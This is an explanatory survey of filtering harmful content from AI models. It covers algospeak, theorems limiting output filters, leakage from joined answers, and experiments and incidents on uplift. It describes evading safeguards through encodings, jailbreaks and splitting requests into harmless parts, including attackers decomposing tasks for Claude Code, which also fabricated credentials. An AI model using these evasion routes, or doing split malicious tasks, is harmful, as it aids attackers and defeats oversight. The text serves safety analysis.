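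A combination list leaves the individual words permitted, which a word list can't do, but someone has to think of each combination in advance. It also ignores how the words relate to each other, so an entry for cat, big and striped would block "My cat has ruined the big striped cushion". Because the rule applies to one message at a time, it has no effect on three messages that each contain one of the words.

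### How well language models decode it

A language model can bring far more knowledge to a coded message than a list can. Fillies and Paschke (2024) ran the first systematic test on algospeak in *Simple LLM based Approach to Counter Algospeak*, with encouraging results. They asked GPT-4 what 69 of the 70 terms from the TikTok interview study meant, leaving out one that had no clear meaning. They then excluded an emoji because GPT-4 would not display an answer. GPT-4 got 79.4% of the remaining 68 terms right. When they repeated the 14 failures with an example sentence, it solved 13, which brought the total to 98.5%.

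That second figure is close to a best case. The researchers told GPT-4 what kind of change to expect, such as a similar sound, and had refined their questions until they worked for more than half of the terms of each kind. The terms had also appeared in the press in 2022, so the model may have learned some of them from articles explaining what they meant. Fillies and Paschke suspect GPT-4 would do worse on newer terms. The test also asked the model to explain terms already identified as coded, which is easier than noticing a code in ordinary text.

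*"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (Wan, Li and Huang, 2026) tested whether five models could identify which Chinese reviews from Google Maps contained coded language. Some reviewers hide a complaint inside a friendly review. The phrase in the paper's title comes from the Chinese for "not tasty", which sounds like "newspaper eat" when spoken quickly. Of the 7,744 reviews in the dataset, 900 contain coded language.

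The usual score for such a task is F1, which combines precision, P (the share of flagged reviews that really are coded), with recall, R (the share of coded reviews that the model flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

DeepSeek-V3.2 did best, with a precision of 0.77, a recall of 0.79 and an F1 of 0.78. Gemini 2.5 Flash found more of the coded reviews (92%), but a third of its flags were wrong. GPT-5-mini scored 0.74, and two small open models scored 0.56 and 0.46. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the scores probably understate what is possible now.

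Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Coded reviews make up 12% of this dataset because the researchers searched for them. In the 5,391 restaurant reviews they read without such a search, they found 19, or 0.35%. If DeepSeek's scores come from the whole dataset, it wrongly flagged about 3% of the ordinary reviews. Among 10,000 typical reviews, it would then catch about 28 of the 35 coded ones and raise about 310 false alarms, so only about one flag in twelve would be right.

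Language models interpret coded language better when they are given background knowledge about codes. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) gave three models a classification of the mechanisms people use to disguise meanings, then tested them on 2,000 hand-labelled posts from TikTok and Bluesky. The models did better with this classification than with four earlier ones or with none, and it also helped more than the others on 800 coded reviews in Chinese. *IYKYK* (2025), which examines extremist groups' private vocabulary, describes a similar finding by Mendelsohn and colleagues (2023), whose language model explained antisemitic code words better when the question included a definition of such words. A list of mechanisms should also stay useful longer than a list of words, since new codes tend to reuse old mechanisms.

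There is a limit on the speakers' side as well, because a code that nobody understands is useless to them. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock model the share of an audience that understands a message as

U(d) ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

Here d is the amount of alteration, β is the amount at which only half the audience still understands, and α sets how sharply understanding falls as d increases. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 3, half the audience understands at d = 3, and only about 12% does at d = 5. A community with more shared background has a higher β, so it can understand more heavily coded language.

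To test this, Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and altered each in seven ways at five levels, which gave 700 items. Seven language models had to judge whether each item was misinformation and, separately, restore the original words. Heavier alteration significantly reduced detection in 42 of the 49 pairings of a model with a type of alteration, and understanding in 33 of them. So the trade-off seems real, but the study used models in place of human readers and tested only 20 English sentences on one subject. Models also sometimes flagged an item as misinformation without being able to restore its words.

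### The cost to legitimate speakers

Crude filters often do the most harm to people they were not meant to target. Yates (2024), in *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*, interviewed the anthropologist Kendra Calhoun, who studied self-censorship on TikTok with Alexia Fawcett. They found that users of all backgrounds censor their own language, but those who expressed the most fear of suppression came mainly from marginalised groups. Many of their examples came from Black, transgender and queer creators. Users even avoided the word "white" because they believed that the platform treated any talk of race as harmful.

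Calhoun points out that TikTok publishes no statistics that would show whose posts it suppresses, so most of the evidence is creators' own reports. Zhao's results are a reason for some caution, since creators can be wrong about moderation. But a mistaken belief still does harm if it makes people garble their sentences or drop a subject. Zhao also warns that altering words can entrench the restriction, because each creator who does it teaches others that the plain word is off limits.

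Some coded terms come to mark a community as well as avoid a filter. TikTok's text-to-speech feature mispronounced a disguised spelling of "lesbian" as "le dollar bean", and lesbian users adopted the phrase as a cheerful name for themselves. A platform that treated the phrase as a warning sign would punish people for describing who they are.

Better decoding doesn't solve this problem and could make it worse. If a filter learns that a coded word means "sex" but still can't tell a lesson from pornography, it will start blocking lessons that used to get through. Fillies and Paschke therefore want decoding combined with moderation that considers context. Language models don't automatically judge context well. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how they moderate slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed, cites 2024 work by Dorn and colleagues, which found that the models were biased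 against the dialect of gender-queer speakers when detecting harmful speech.

### What carries over to AI models

The most important difference is who has to understand the message. On a social platform, the speaker wants other people to understand it without the filter detecting it. Someone asking an AI model for something needs the model itself to understand, or the answer will be useless. If the model can work out that "Gerald" means "tiger" well enough to describe one, it has the information it needs to refuse. Whether it does refuse depends on its training, which may have tied refusal to particular wording, as Xue and colleagues found with refusal triggers.

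A separate classifier can still miss a coded meaning, because it may be a smaller model with a weaker grasp of language than the one it guards. It may also lack the context that gives a coded word its meaning, which is one reason to let it judge the answer together with the conversation.

The code also serves a different purpose. The Instagram users already had the ideas they were sharing, and the ban was meant to stop those ideas from spreading. Someone seeking uplift from an AI model wants knowledge or skill they lack. Likes and comments on respelled tags therefore don't measure how much a person could gain from a model, and renaming a concept doesn't teach anyone about it.

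The harms to legitimate users carry over more directly. A model that refuses a request because of a word makes the same mistake as the filter that removed a video about harassment, and people who regularly discuss sensitive subjects for good reasons will be wrongly refused more often. Some will learn to reword their requests to avoid refusals, as TikTok's creators did to avoid filters, which makes them harder to tell apart from people with something to hide.

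Renaming should become less of a problem as models get better at language, at least where a capable model does the checking. Better language skills won't solve composition when the parts arrive separately. The skunk meme is hard to classify, but its sentence and picture arrive together, so a sufficiently good classifier can judge the whole. WeChat's four terms were each harmless and arrived one at a time, so even a filter with a perfect command of English would have passed them if it had judged each message alone.

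## Why judging each answer separately cannot give a guarantee

Many filters for AI models judge one answer at a time, much as WeChat's judged one message at a time. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that such a filter cannot give a guarantee, however much its judgement improves.

They describe a filter as a function f. If P is the set of permitted strings (a string is any sequence of characters), then

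f(x) = x if x is in P, and otherwise some x′ in P

where x′ might be a refusal. The filter is only as good as its test for membership of P. That test is easy for a list of banned words, so Glukhov and colleagues concentrate on rules about meaning. They give two reasons why no test for such rules can be perfect, and then argue that even a perfect one would not be enough.

### Rules about what a program does

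A developer may want to forbid a language model from writing programs that do certain things. Suppose the rule forbids any program that ever prints the word "tiger". Searching the code for "tiger" isn't enough, because a program can assemble the word from single letters while it runs.

Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no algorithm can apply this kind of rule correctly to every program. Suppose a program Q prints nothing, and a second program runs Q and then prints "tiger". The second program breaks the rule if and only if Q stops. A perfect filter could therefore be used to determine whether any such Q stops, which Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do for all programs.

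*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that if a model can produce every finite string, a filter can block every forbidden string and no permitted ones exactly when some algorithm can decide whether any given string is forbidden. If no such algorithm exists, every filter misjudges infinitely many strings, so a filter that lets no forbidden string through must block infinitely many permitted ones.

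Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem "does not technically apply" to real models, because they can't produce every finite string and real computers have limited memory. Amer and colleagues add that if answers have a maximum length, the forbidden ones form a finite list, and that list is a perfect filter. But nobody could write it out, because a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of just 100 tokens. Amer and colleagues also prove that no single algorithm, given a length limit, can produce the right filter for a rule of this kind.

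A developer can also avoid the problem by changing the rule or where it applies. If every program has to finish within a stated number of steps, the filter can run it and check the result. Or a supervising program can check each action as it happens and stop the run just before "tiger" appears. This always works if the supervisor can observe and stop every action, because it doesn't have to predict what the program will do.

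Rice's theorem is therefore the weakest of the three arguments about whether concepts can be suppressed. It guarantees that hard cases exist, but not that anyone can find or exploit them. In *Position*, a later version of the paper, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) accept that attackers may not be able to exploit these cases reliably, and that insisting on a verifiable filter may be "overly conservative". They still have a point about practice, since virus writers have kept detection difficult even though all the computers involved are finite.

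### Codes that the filter does not have

The next argument holds even when answers have a maximum length. It rests on the plausible principle that a coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden for anyone who can decode it. For example, a French translation of a forbidden English text is no safer for someone who reads French.

Glukhov and colleagues also assume that the model can apply any reversible encoding a user describes, and that the filter receives only the model's output and has no information about which encodings the user has. They then prove that the filter must permit either every string or none.

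Suppose that the sentence "The cat is asleep" is permitted and a description of a tiger is forbidden. One possible encoding swaps these two strings and leaves every other string unchanged. The model could have produced "The cat is asleep" by applying this encoding to the description, and a user who had the encoding could recover the description. By the principle above, the sentence is then forbidden, which contradicts the assumption that it is permitted. The same reasoning applies to any pair of permitted and forbidden strings, so either every string is permitted or every string is forbidden.

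The proof is correct, but it relies on strong assumptions. The first is that the model can carry out any encoding. Glukhov and colleagues noted in 2023 that models often made mistakes on such tasks, but expected tools such as code interpreters to remove this obstacle. The obstacle is smaller now.

The assumption that users can choose any encoding is harder to accept. An encoding that swaps one specific description of a tiger for one specific sentence has to contain the description, so a user who has the encoding already has the description and gains nothing from the answer. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers usually don't know the text in advance and would need an encoding that works on any text. The output of such an encoding often won't look like an ordinary sentence. A filter could block any output it can't interpret, but it would then also block puzzles and compressed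 data.

The proof also treats a string as forbidden if some user might be able to decode it. A developer who considers how likely decoding is and accepts a small risk can permit some strings and forbid others. The result covers filters that receive only the output, and Glukhov and colleagues say that it doesn't apply to a filter that also receives the user's input, where a request for an encoding would normally appear.

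The theorem is compatible with Amer and colleagues' finding that a perfect filter always exists for answers of limited length, because the two papers define "forbidden" differently. Amer and colleagues forbid a fixed set of strings, whereas for Glukhov and colleagues, whether a string is forbidden depends on what the recipient can decode. The same sentence may therefore be harmless to one person and forbidden to another, and a filter that receives only the sentence can't distinguish between the two recipients.

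An answer can carry hidden content without an agreed code. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models' answers to harmless requests can contain traces of a secret in the prompt, and that a judge reading only the text would miss those traces.

### Permitted answers that a user joins

Suppose now that the filter is perfect, there are no codes, and every answer really is harmless alone. Glukhov and colleagues describe a forbidden text w as a structure S filled with permitted parts:

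w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

In the tiger example, the structure is the knowledge that one animal is a cat, big and striped. The filter can judge every part correctly without ever receiving this structure. Glukhov and colleagues call this kind of decomposition a mosaic. They note that the idea appears in Isaac Asimov's fiction about robots that may not harm people, where several robots each perform a step that looks innocent and the steps together cause harm.

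Glukhov and colleagues argue that if a filter permits even two different answers, each answer can in principle carry one bit of information, and enough bits can spell out any text. In the game of Twenty Questions, for example, twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2²⁰ things, or just over a million. This is an extreme case that assumes nothing checks the user's requests. Under that assumption, a stricter limit on individual answers can only slow the flow of information, unless it forces the model to always give the same answer.

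The argument has a practical weakness, which its proponents point out. The user must know the structure and which parts to ask for. For example, a model that will output any letter of the alphabet in a sense makes every forbidden text available, but only someone who already knows the text can put the letters in order.

Family trees are at the other extreme. If one answer reveals that Anna's mother is Beth and another that Beth's brother is Carl, anybody can work out that Carl is Anna's uncle. People already know how family relationships combine, so they need only the individual facts. Most real subjects lie between the alphabet and the family tree, and Glukhov and colleagues conclude that the risk needs to be assessed case by case.

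This argument isn't a theorem about every possible system, but it's harder to avoid than the other two. It requires only a user who can ask more than one question, not unlimited computing power or exotic encodings. A provider could in theory approve a fixed list of questions and answers and check every combination in advance, but even 1,000 answers form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million sets of three. A model limited to those answers would also be little more than a lookup table.

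### Measuring what an answer leaks

If every answer in a mosaic is permitted, counting forbidden answers will never detect one. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, therefore measure what the user learns. They compare how strongly the user believes in the correct, forbidden answer before and after talking to the model:

leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

Here p₀ is the probability the user assigned to the forbidden answer at the start, and p₁ is the probability at the end. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

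Suppose zookeepers may not reveal what lives in a closed enclosure. A child assigns a probability of 0.1 to the right answer, a tiger. After the keepers give some permitted answers about the animal's size, coat and diet, the child's probability rises to 0.9. The leakage is 0.9 × log 9, or about 1.98 nats. Another child's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.009, so the leakage is 0.009 × log 9, or about 0.02 nats.

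Both children became nine times as confident, so the logarithm alone would give them the same score, about 2.20. Multiplying by the final belief makes the second child's leakage a hundred times smaller than the first's, which is sensible because the second child still has almost no idea what is in the enclosure. The formula also accounts for prior knowledge: someone who moves from 0.5 to 0.9 gains only about 0.53 nats.

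Glukhov and colleagues tested 35 WMDP biology questions that a filter had marked as unsafe. With one of the two attacking models they tried, average leakage was 0.95 from joined answers and 0.43 from a jailbreaking method.

Leakage is closer to uplift than a count of forbidden answers is, because it starts from what the user could already do and can cover many answers at once. But it measures belief in an answer, not the ability to carry out a task. It also needs a definite set of forbidden answers, which multiple-choice questions supply but a description like "everything that would help somebody understand tigers" does not.

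### A limit on each answer

A provider who accepts that answers leak can try to cap the amount. Suppose a safeguard keeps the expected leakage of any single answer at or below ε, whatever the user asks and whatever the user believed beforehand. Glukhov and colleagues prove that k answers together then leak at most

k × ε + D

The first term adds up the leakage allowed for each answer. If each answer may leak 0.05 nats, 40 answers may leak 2 nats, about as much as the first child learned at the zoo.

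The dependence term D is the total information that each answer after the first shares with the earlier ones, once the forbidden fact is known. It is zero if the answers are independent given that fact, or if the fact determines them completely.

D can matter more than the budget. Suppose an enclosure holds either a tiger or a lion, a visitor considers both equally likely, and the keeper may not reveal which it is. The keeper tosses a coin. One permitted answer gives the result of the toss. The other is "yes" if the coin shows heads and the animal is a tiger, or if the coin shows tails and the animal is a lion, and "no" otherwise.

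Neither answer alone moves the visitor's belief from 0.5, so ε is zero. Together they raise it to 1 and leak log 2, or 0.69 nats, all of it from D. A safeguard that measured each answer's leakage separately would detect none. Real answers are rarely this contrived, but the example shows why a small ε is not enough for a guarantee. The provider also needs to know how the answers relate to each other.

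Glukhov and colleagues offer one safeguard that meets the limit. It adapts randomised response, a technique that protects people who answer surveys. With probability t, the user receives the model's answer. Otherwise the user receives something useless, such as an empty string. The right probability is

t = ε / L

or 1 if ε is greater than L. L is the most that any single unprotected answer could be expected to leak. If L is 1.98 nats and the provider tolerates 0.1 nats per answer, t is about 0.05, so the model answers one request in 20. If the provider wants ten answers together to stay within 0.1 nats, and D is zero, ε has to be 0.01 and the model answers only one request in 200.

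This guarantee is also weaker than it looks because it limits only the average leakage, and the one answer in 20 that gets through is complete.

### The bill for legitimate users

Legitimate users receive the empty answers too. If those are worthless to them, the benefit they can expect from the model falls to the same fraction t of what it was. A less crude safeguard might do better, so Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit for every safeguard that keeps leakage within ε. What a legitimate user can learn from an answer is at most

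ε + H + R

H is how uncertain the user would still be about their own question if they knew the forbidden answer. R is how much an attacker would learn from the model's answer about the permitted possibilities, for example that the enclosure holds a zebra. The limit holds for every forbidden question and every attacker that the safeguard covers, so the smallest value of H + R determines it.

If a zoologist wants to know exactly what the rule forbids, the forbidden answer would settle the question, so H is zero and the zoologist can learn hardly more than ε unless R is large. Knowing about tigers doesn't help someone who wants to bake bread, so H is large and the theorem sets no meaningful limit. A student of zebras falls somewhere between these cases.

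Glukhov and colleagues conclude that a trade-off between safety and usefulness is inevitable. Their theorem supports this for dual-use knowledge, where legitimate and forbidden questions overlap. It doesn't show how large the overlap is for any real subject, or that a good safeguard has to make a model worse for everyone. Randomised response makes the model less useful for every request it covers, but that is a feature of this particular safeguard.

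### Why the approach works for privacy

Statisticians faced the problem of composition earlier. Glukhov and colleagues recount that people who published data about individuals used to rely on removing names and other identifiers to protect privacy. This failed because the remaining details, taken together, often matched only one person, and a reader with some background information could identify them.

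Differential privacy, which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork introduced in 2006, limits each release of information instead. It compares any two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and requires for every possible result that

Pr(result from one dataset) ≤ e^ε × Pr(same result from the other)

Differential privacy usually works by adding random noise. Its parameter ε plays a similar role to the leakage limit, but it bounds the ratio between two probabilities. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, calls composition the most important property of differential privacy. Composition means that several independent analyses remain private together as long as each is private on its own. In the simplest version, the values of ε add up. One release with ε = 0.1 can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most 1.11,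 and ten such releases by at most 2.72.

No dependence term appears here because each release must meet a stricter requirement. The requirement has to hold whatever everyone else's data is, so it must hold even against a reader who knows all of that data. Each release also needs fresh noise. The zookeeper's "yes" or "no" would fail such a requirement, because a visitor who already knew how the coin fell would learn the animal from the answer.

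Differential privacy is established enough that NIST, the US standards agency, has published Near, Darais and colleagues' *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025). It is practical because a useful statistic, such as the average height of a city's residents, barely depends on any one resident, so noise that hides one person leaves the average almost unchanged. But a forbidden concept shares knowledge with permitted ones. A model uses the same knowledge of stripes to answer questions about tigers and zebras, so noise that hid tigers to this standard would spoil many answers about zebras.

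### Judging the set instead of the item

Governments that keep secrets can judge a collection as a whole instead of judging each item separately. Under a US federal regulation, *§ 1203.302*, officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items only if it reveals an additional association or relationship that the items don't reveal separately and that itself meets the standard for secrecy. That standard comes from *Executive Order 13526* (2009), the Obama administration's order on national security information.

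The regulation treats the relationship between items as information in its own right, so a compilation can be classified even if each item in it is unclassified. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, which first appeared as an article in 1992, concedes that at first sight it may seem obvious that such compilations should stay unclassified, but that view overlooks the relationship. In the toy world, "cat", "big" and "striped" would stay public, and an official could still classify a page that listed all three as properties of one animal.

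The rule is a good model for an AI provider in that it forbids the whole without forbidding the parts. But it needs an official who sees the whole compilation. The items remain unclassified, so a reader who collects them from separate publications can rebuild the same page. A provider that judges each answer separately never sees the compilation, and even a monitor that receives many requests may miss those that a user spreads over several accounts. The remaining option is to classify some of the items too, which would restrict their legitimate uses.

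### Filters that are weaker than the model

The arguments so far apply to filters of any size or speed. In practice, filters are usually much smaller than the models they guard, because a large filter adds delay and cost. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this size difference creates a separate limit on filtering, even in a single exchange where the user combines nothing.

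The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which one person can set quickly but which take anyone else a long time to solve, however many computers work on them in parallel. If such puzzles exist, then for some models there are harmful requests that no filter running much faster than the model can tell from harmless ones. This is roughly because only the model runs long enough to work out what such a request means.

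A similar result holds for filters that check answers. It holds even if the filter has somewhat more computing power than the model, provided that finding out whether an answer is harmful takes far more computing power than the filter has.

The theorems assume that at least one kind of time-lock puzzle is secure, and cryptographers have proposed several. More importantly, they prove only that some model defeats every fast filter. Ball and colleagues construct that model for the purpose and admit that its behaviour may be contrived, so the theorems don't imply that the filter on any existing chatbot must fail. They do rule out a fast filter that works for every model without access to the model's internals.

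The version published the following year, Ball, Gluch and colleagues' *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), turns this into practical advice for providers, who can't expect a filter outside the model to be reliable if it uses far less computing power than the model. The theorem doesn't cover request filters that match the model's computing power or can read its internal activations.

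### What the theorems leave open

These results all concern guarantees, and a filter can be very useful without one. Amer and colleagues give a short argument for this. Whatever people ask a model, some finite set of answers covers, say, 99% of what it produces. A filter that passes the permitted answers in this set and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden answer through, and wrongly blocks less than 1% of answers. Someone still has to judge each answer in the set correctly, and no single algorithm can do that for every rule and every set, but no theorem shows that the average error must be above zero.

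Ordinary users and attackers need separate accounting, because an attacker looks for the answers on which the filter fails. Amer and colleagues show that the expected loss from one use of the model is at least

α × σ × λ

where α is the share of uses that come from attackers, σ is the chance that an attacker gets a forbidden answer past the filter, and λ is the least damage that such an answer does. If nothing else causes damage and every success costs the same, the expected loss is exactly this product. Reducing σ from 50% to 1% then makes the loss 50 times smaller, although no theorem would count the improved filter as a guarantee. Amer and colleagues recommend that rules about meaning should state a tolerated error rate, for a stated kind of use and a stated attacker, instead of promising that a system will never produce something.

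If a provider cuts the leakage limit from 0.05 to 0.01 nats per answer, and D is zero, a user can still in principle collect 2 nats by joining answers, but needs at least 200 answers on average instead of 40. Each additional request takes the user time and gives the provider another chance to notice a pattern. Whether these obstacles stop anyone depends on how much people gain in practice from joining permitted answers, which only experiments can establish.

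## How much a user gains by combining permitted answers

To measure the gain from combining permitted answers, a researcher needs success rates on the same forbidden tasks under three conditions: a weak model without safeguards works alone, someone asks a strong, guarded model directly, and the weak model builds a result from the answers the strong model gives. Brown and colleagues measure uplift as the success rate of the two models together minus that of the weak model alone.

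Suppose a test has 100 four-option questions about tigers. A small free model gets 25 right, which is what guessing would give. The guarded model refuses nearly all the questions and gets 2 right. Together the two models get 55. The uplift is 30 points, because the user could have got 25 right with the small model alone. The 53-point difference between the combined score and the guarded model's score shows how much the refusals fail to protect, but it overstates what the user gained.

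### Why easy tasks hide the effect

If the small model could already answer 90 of the questions, the guarded model could add at most 10 points. Brown and colleagues find that most existing safety tests have this problem, since a search engine or an unguarded open model is enough to solve them. Most models they tried scored above 80% on the parts of HarmBench (a widely used test) that deal with cybercrime and with chemical and biological harm. Such a test would show little gain from combining permitted answers, even if doing so helped a great deal with harder work.

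The effect doesn't show up on WMDP either, but for a different reason. Strong models answer its questions directly, so users don't need to split them, and splitting them made the results worse. That drop is also evidence that the gains on refused questions don't come merely from using more computation on each one.

Brown and colleagues therefore built a test for people who design defences. They kept a question only if several strong models willing to answer it agreed on the answer, safety-trained Claude models refused it, and weak models usually got it wrong. About 1% of the candidates passed, leaving 50 questions in biology, and the test has another 15 in cybersecurity. Researchers must apply for access. Models' scores on the biology questions correlate at 0.94 with their general ability in biology, compared with 0.11 for WMDP's biology questions. The test is small, though, and it uses agreement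 between models as a proxy for correctness, so a mistake they share would count as a right answer.

### What the combination achieved

The weak model in the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, scored close to guessing on its own. These are the shares of the biology questions answered correctly with four of the guarded models:

| Guarded model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak tested | Combined answers |
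|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

If guessing gives 25%, the uplift from GPT-5 is about 26 points. Combining answers beat every jailbreak by a wide margin against GPT-5, which refused the most, but did worse than jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused the least. This is expected if refusal training mainly protects the finished concept. The gains on the cybersecurity questions were smaller, partly because the models refused fewer of those to begin with.

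Refusals were still of some use. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the partial questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 42.0%, so more than half of the parts covered by the weak model's questions were not permitted, at least as the weak model worded them. Success was higher for models that answered a larger share of the partial questions.

Brown and colleagues also tested whether a monitor that reads one prompt at a time could detect the partial questions. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier, reached 0.60 on partial questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on examples of each raised these to 0.76 and 0.89.

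The task was hard because the harmless prompts were pieces of WMDP questions and so covered similar subjects. Such a monitor would wrongly block students and researchers who ask about biology, so these prompts are a more relevant test than requests for recipes, which would be easier to tell from the harmful pieces. The best monitor with access to a user's earlier prompts did better, at 0.86.

Before this test, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) had shown more generally that people can achieve harmful results far more often with a combination of models than with any one of them.

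### A hacking campaign in small pieces

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented real case. In September 2025 the company detected a campaign that it attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. They gave Claude small tasks that looked innocent and left out the context that would have revealed the tasks' purpose.

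Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions per intrusion campaign. Claude sometimes invented login details or reported public information as secret. Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them over ten days.

The case shows that capable attackers use decomposition, but it can't show how much they gained from it. They also lied to Claude about whom it was working for, so splitting the tasks was not their only method. And nobody knows what the same group would have achieved without AI. Its members chose the targets and built the system that directed Claude, so the plan was their own. They seem to have gained mostly speed and labour.

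Anthropic's later reports suggest that this way of working has spread. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, combining the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the likely damage. The share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Technical skill correlated with the rest of the score at only 0.28. The 2025 espionage group scored 100. It used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk users, but differed from them in how it linked the steps together.

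Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) makes stronger claims, under the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". It describes lone individuals and criminal groups running campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. But Anthropic can study only the accounts it catches, and it presents these cases as notable, not typical. Better detection may also explain some of the rise that Guru and colleagues found. Neither the risk scores nor the case studies isolate the gain from combining permitted answers, since users can misuse a model in many other ways.

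### What the user has to bring

A user who gets every part from permitted answers still has to combine them. Someone with separate answers about comparing two numbers, swapping them and repeating a step doesn't yet have a sorting program. They have to know how the parts fit together, notice when one is wrong and, in many fields, be able to do hands-on work.

The experiments with models support the first of these requirements, but also show that it can be modest. When Brown and colleagues improved the questions that the weak model asked, the combined score with o3 rose from 52.0% to 68.8%, even though the weak model was no better at the test by itself. Knowing what to ask is evidently a separate skill, which a model can learn without knowing the answers. But a multiple-choice test provides much of the structure by stating the goal and including the right answer among four options, which no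 real project does.

Whether a user can check the pieces depends heavily on the field. A user can run a sorting program on a short list and see within a second whether it works. In a laboratory, a user may discover a bad choice only after days of work, and may not be able to tell from the failure which step caused it.

Brown and colleagues suggest that a weak model can serve as a cheap, imperfect substitute for an unskilled person. Trials with people give better evidence, although they measure the gain from AI help in general, not from permitted answers alone.

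Novices gain a lot on tasks done entirely at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little biology experience difficult problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to several leading models of 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with the internet but no AI had scores on four of the test sets, and the novices with AI did better than them on three. Of the participants, 89.6% reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

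The ratio makes the gain look larger than the underlying rates do. According to *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, accuracy was about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so the novices with AI were still wrong most of the time. The models alone also often did better than the novices using them. This fits the reply about parts and wholes, since the models could produce good answers that these users failed to draw out or recognise.

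The gain has been much harder to find in laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks, the novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks used in virology, without human guidance. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

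With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more people in the AI group than in the control group. A later analysis pooled the tasks and estimated the gain on a typical task at a factor of 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI probably helped somewhat, but a large effect is unlikely for those models and those users. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers, so participants could get at least as much from them as someone limited to permitted answers. Participants averaged 23 prompts a day, which gave them many answers to combine.

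Many people took this as proof that hands-on skill, or "tacit knowledge", is the real barrier. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the participants' notebooks and conversations and found a more complicated explanation. In one task, people had to choose materials and a method before starting the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them (21%) completed the task. But many had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 had used the right materials with the right method in their last attempt, and 12 successes out of 29 is 41%.

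The second figure may overstate the novices' ability, since those who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. But the models had often given bad advice, and the researchers found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most. Some of the novices' apparent lack of skill was therefore a lack of correct advice, which newer models can supply.

A researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, writes that the trial's result surprised most of the experts who had made forecasts and led some to lower their estimates of the risk (METR, 2026). The researcher describes the trial as a snapshot of mid-2025 and warns that it may understate what people can do once they learn to use the models well. For example, 40% of participants with AI never showed it a picture of their work.

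Inexperience is also unreliable as a lasting protection. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on users' inexperience. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI agents can increasingly carry out some design workflows, so the computational work already requires less skill from the user.

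### Who gains most, and for how long

The evidence suggests that people with intermediate skill gain the most from combining permitted answers. A beginner may not know what to ask for or may not notice a wrong answer, and an expert already has most of the parts. Someone who understands the overall plan and can test the results, but lacks certain parts or the time to produce them, can turn permitted answers into something that works. Experts still gain speed, which may matter more than knowledge to a group attacking thirty organisations at once. Beginners gain most when the work is done on a computer and mistakes show up quickly, and they gain more as models take over more of the planning and checking.

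The gain also depends on the strength of the freely available model. Brown and colleagues repeated their biology test, replacing the weak model with stronger open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Qwen3-235B scored 73% both alone and with GPT-5's help, but reached 85% with help from Gemini 2.5. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 34% to 71% with GPT-5's help, but its low starting score partly reflects refusals. A user who trained those refusals away would raise the starting score, so much of the 37-point gain would disappear.

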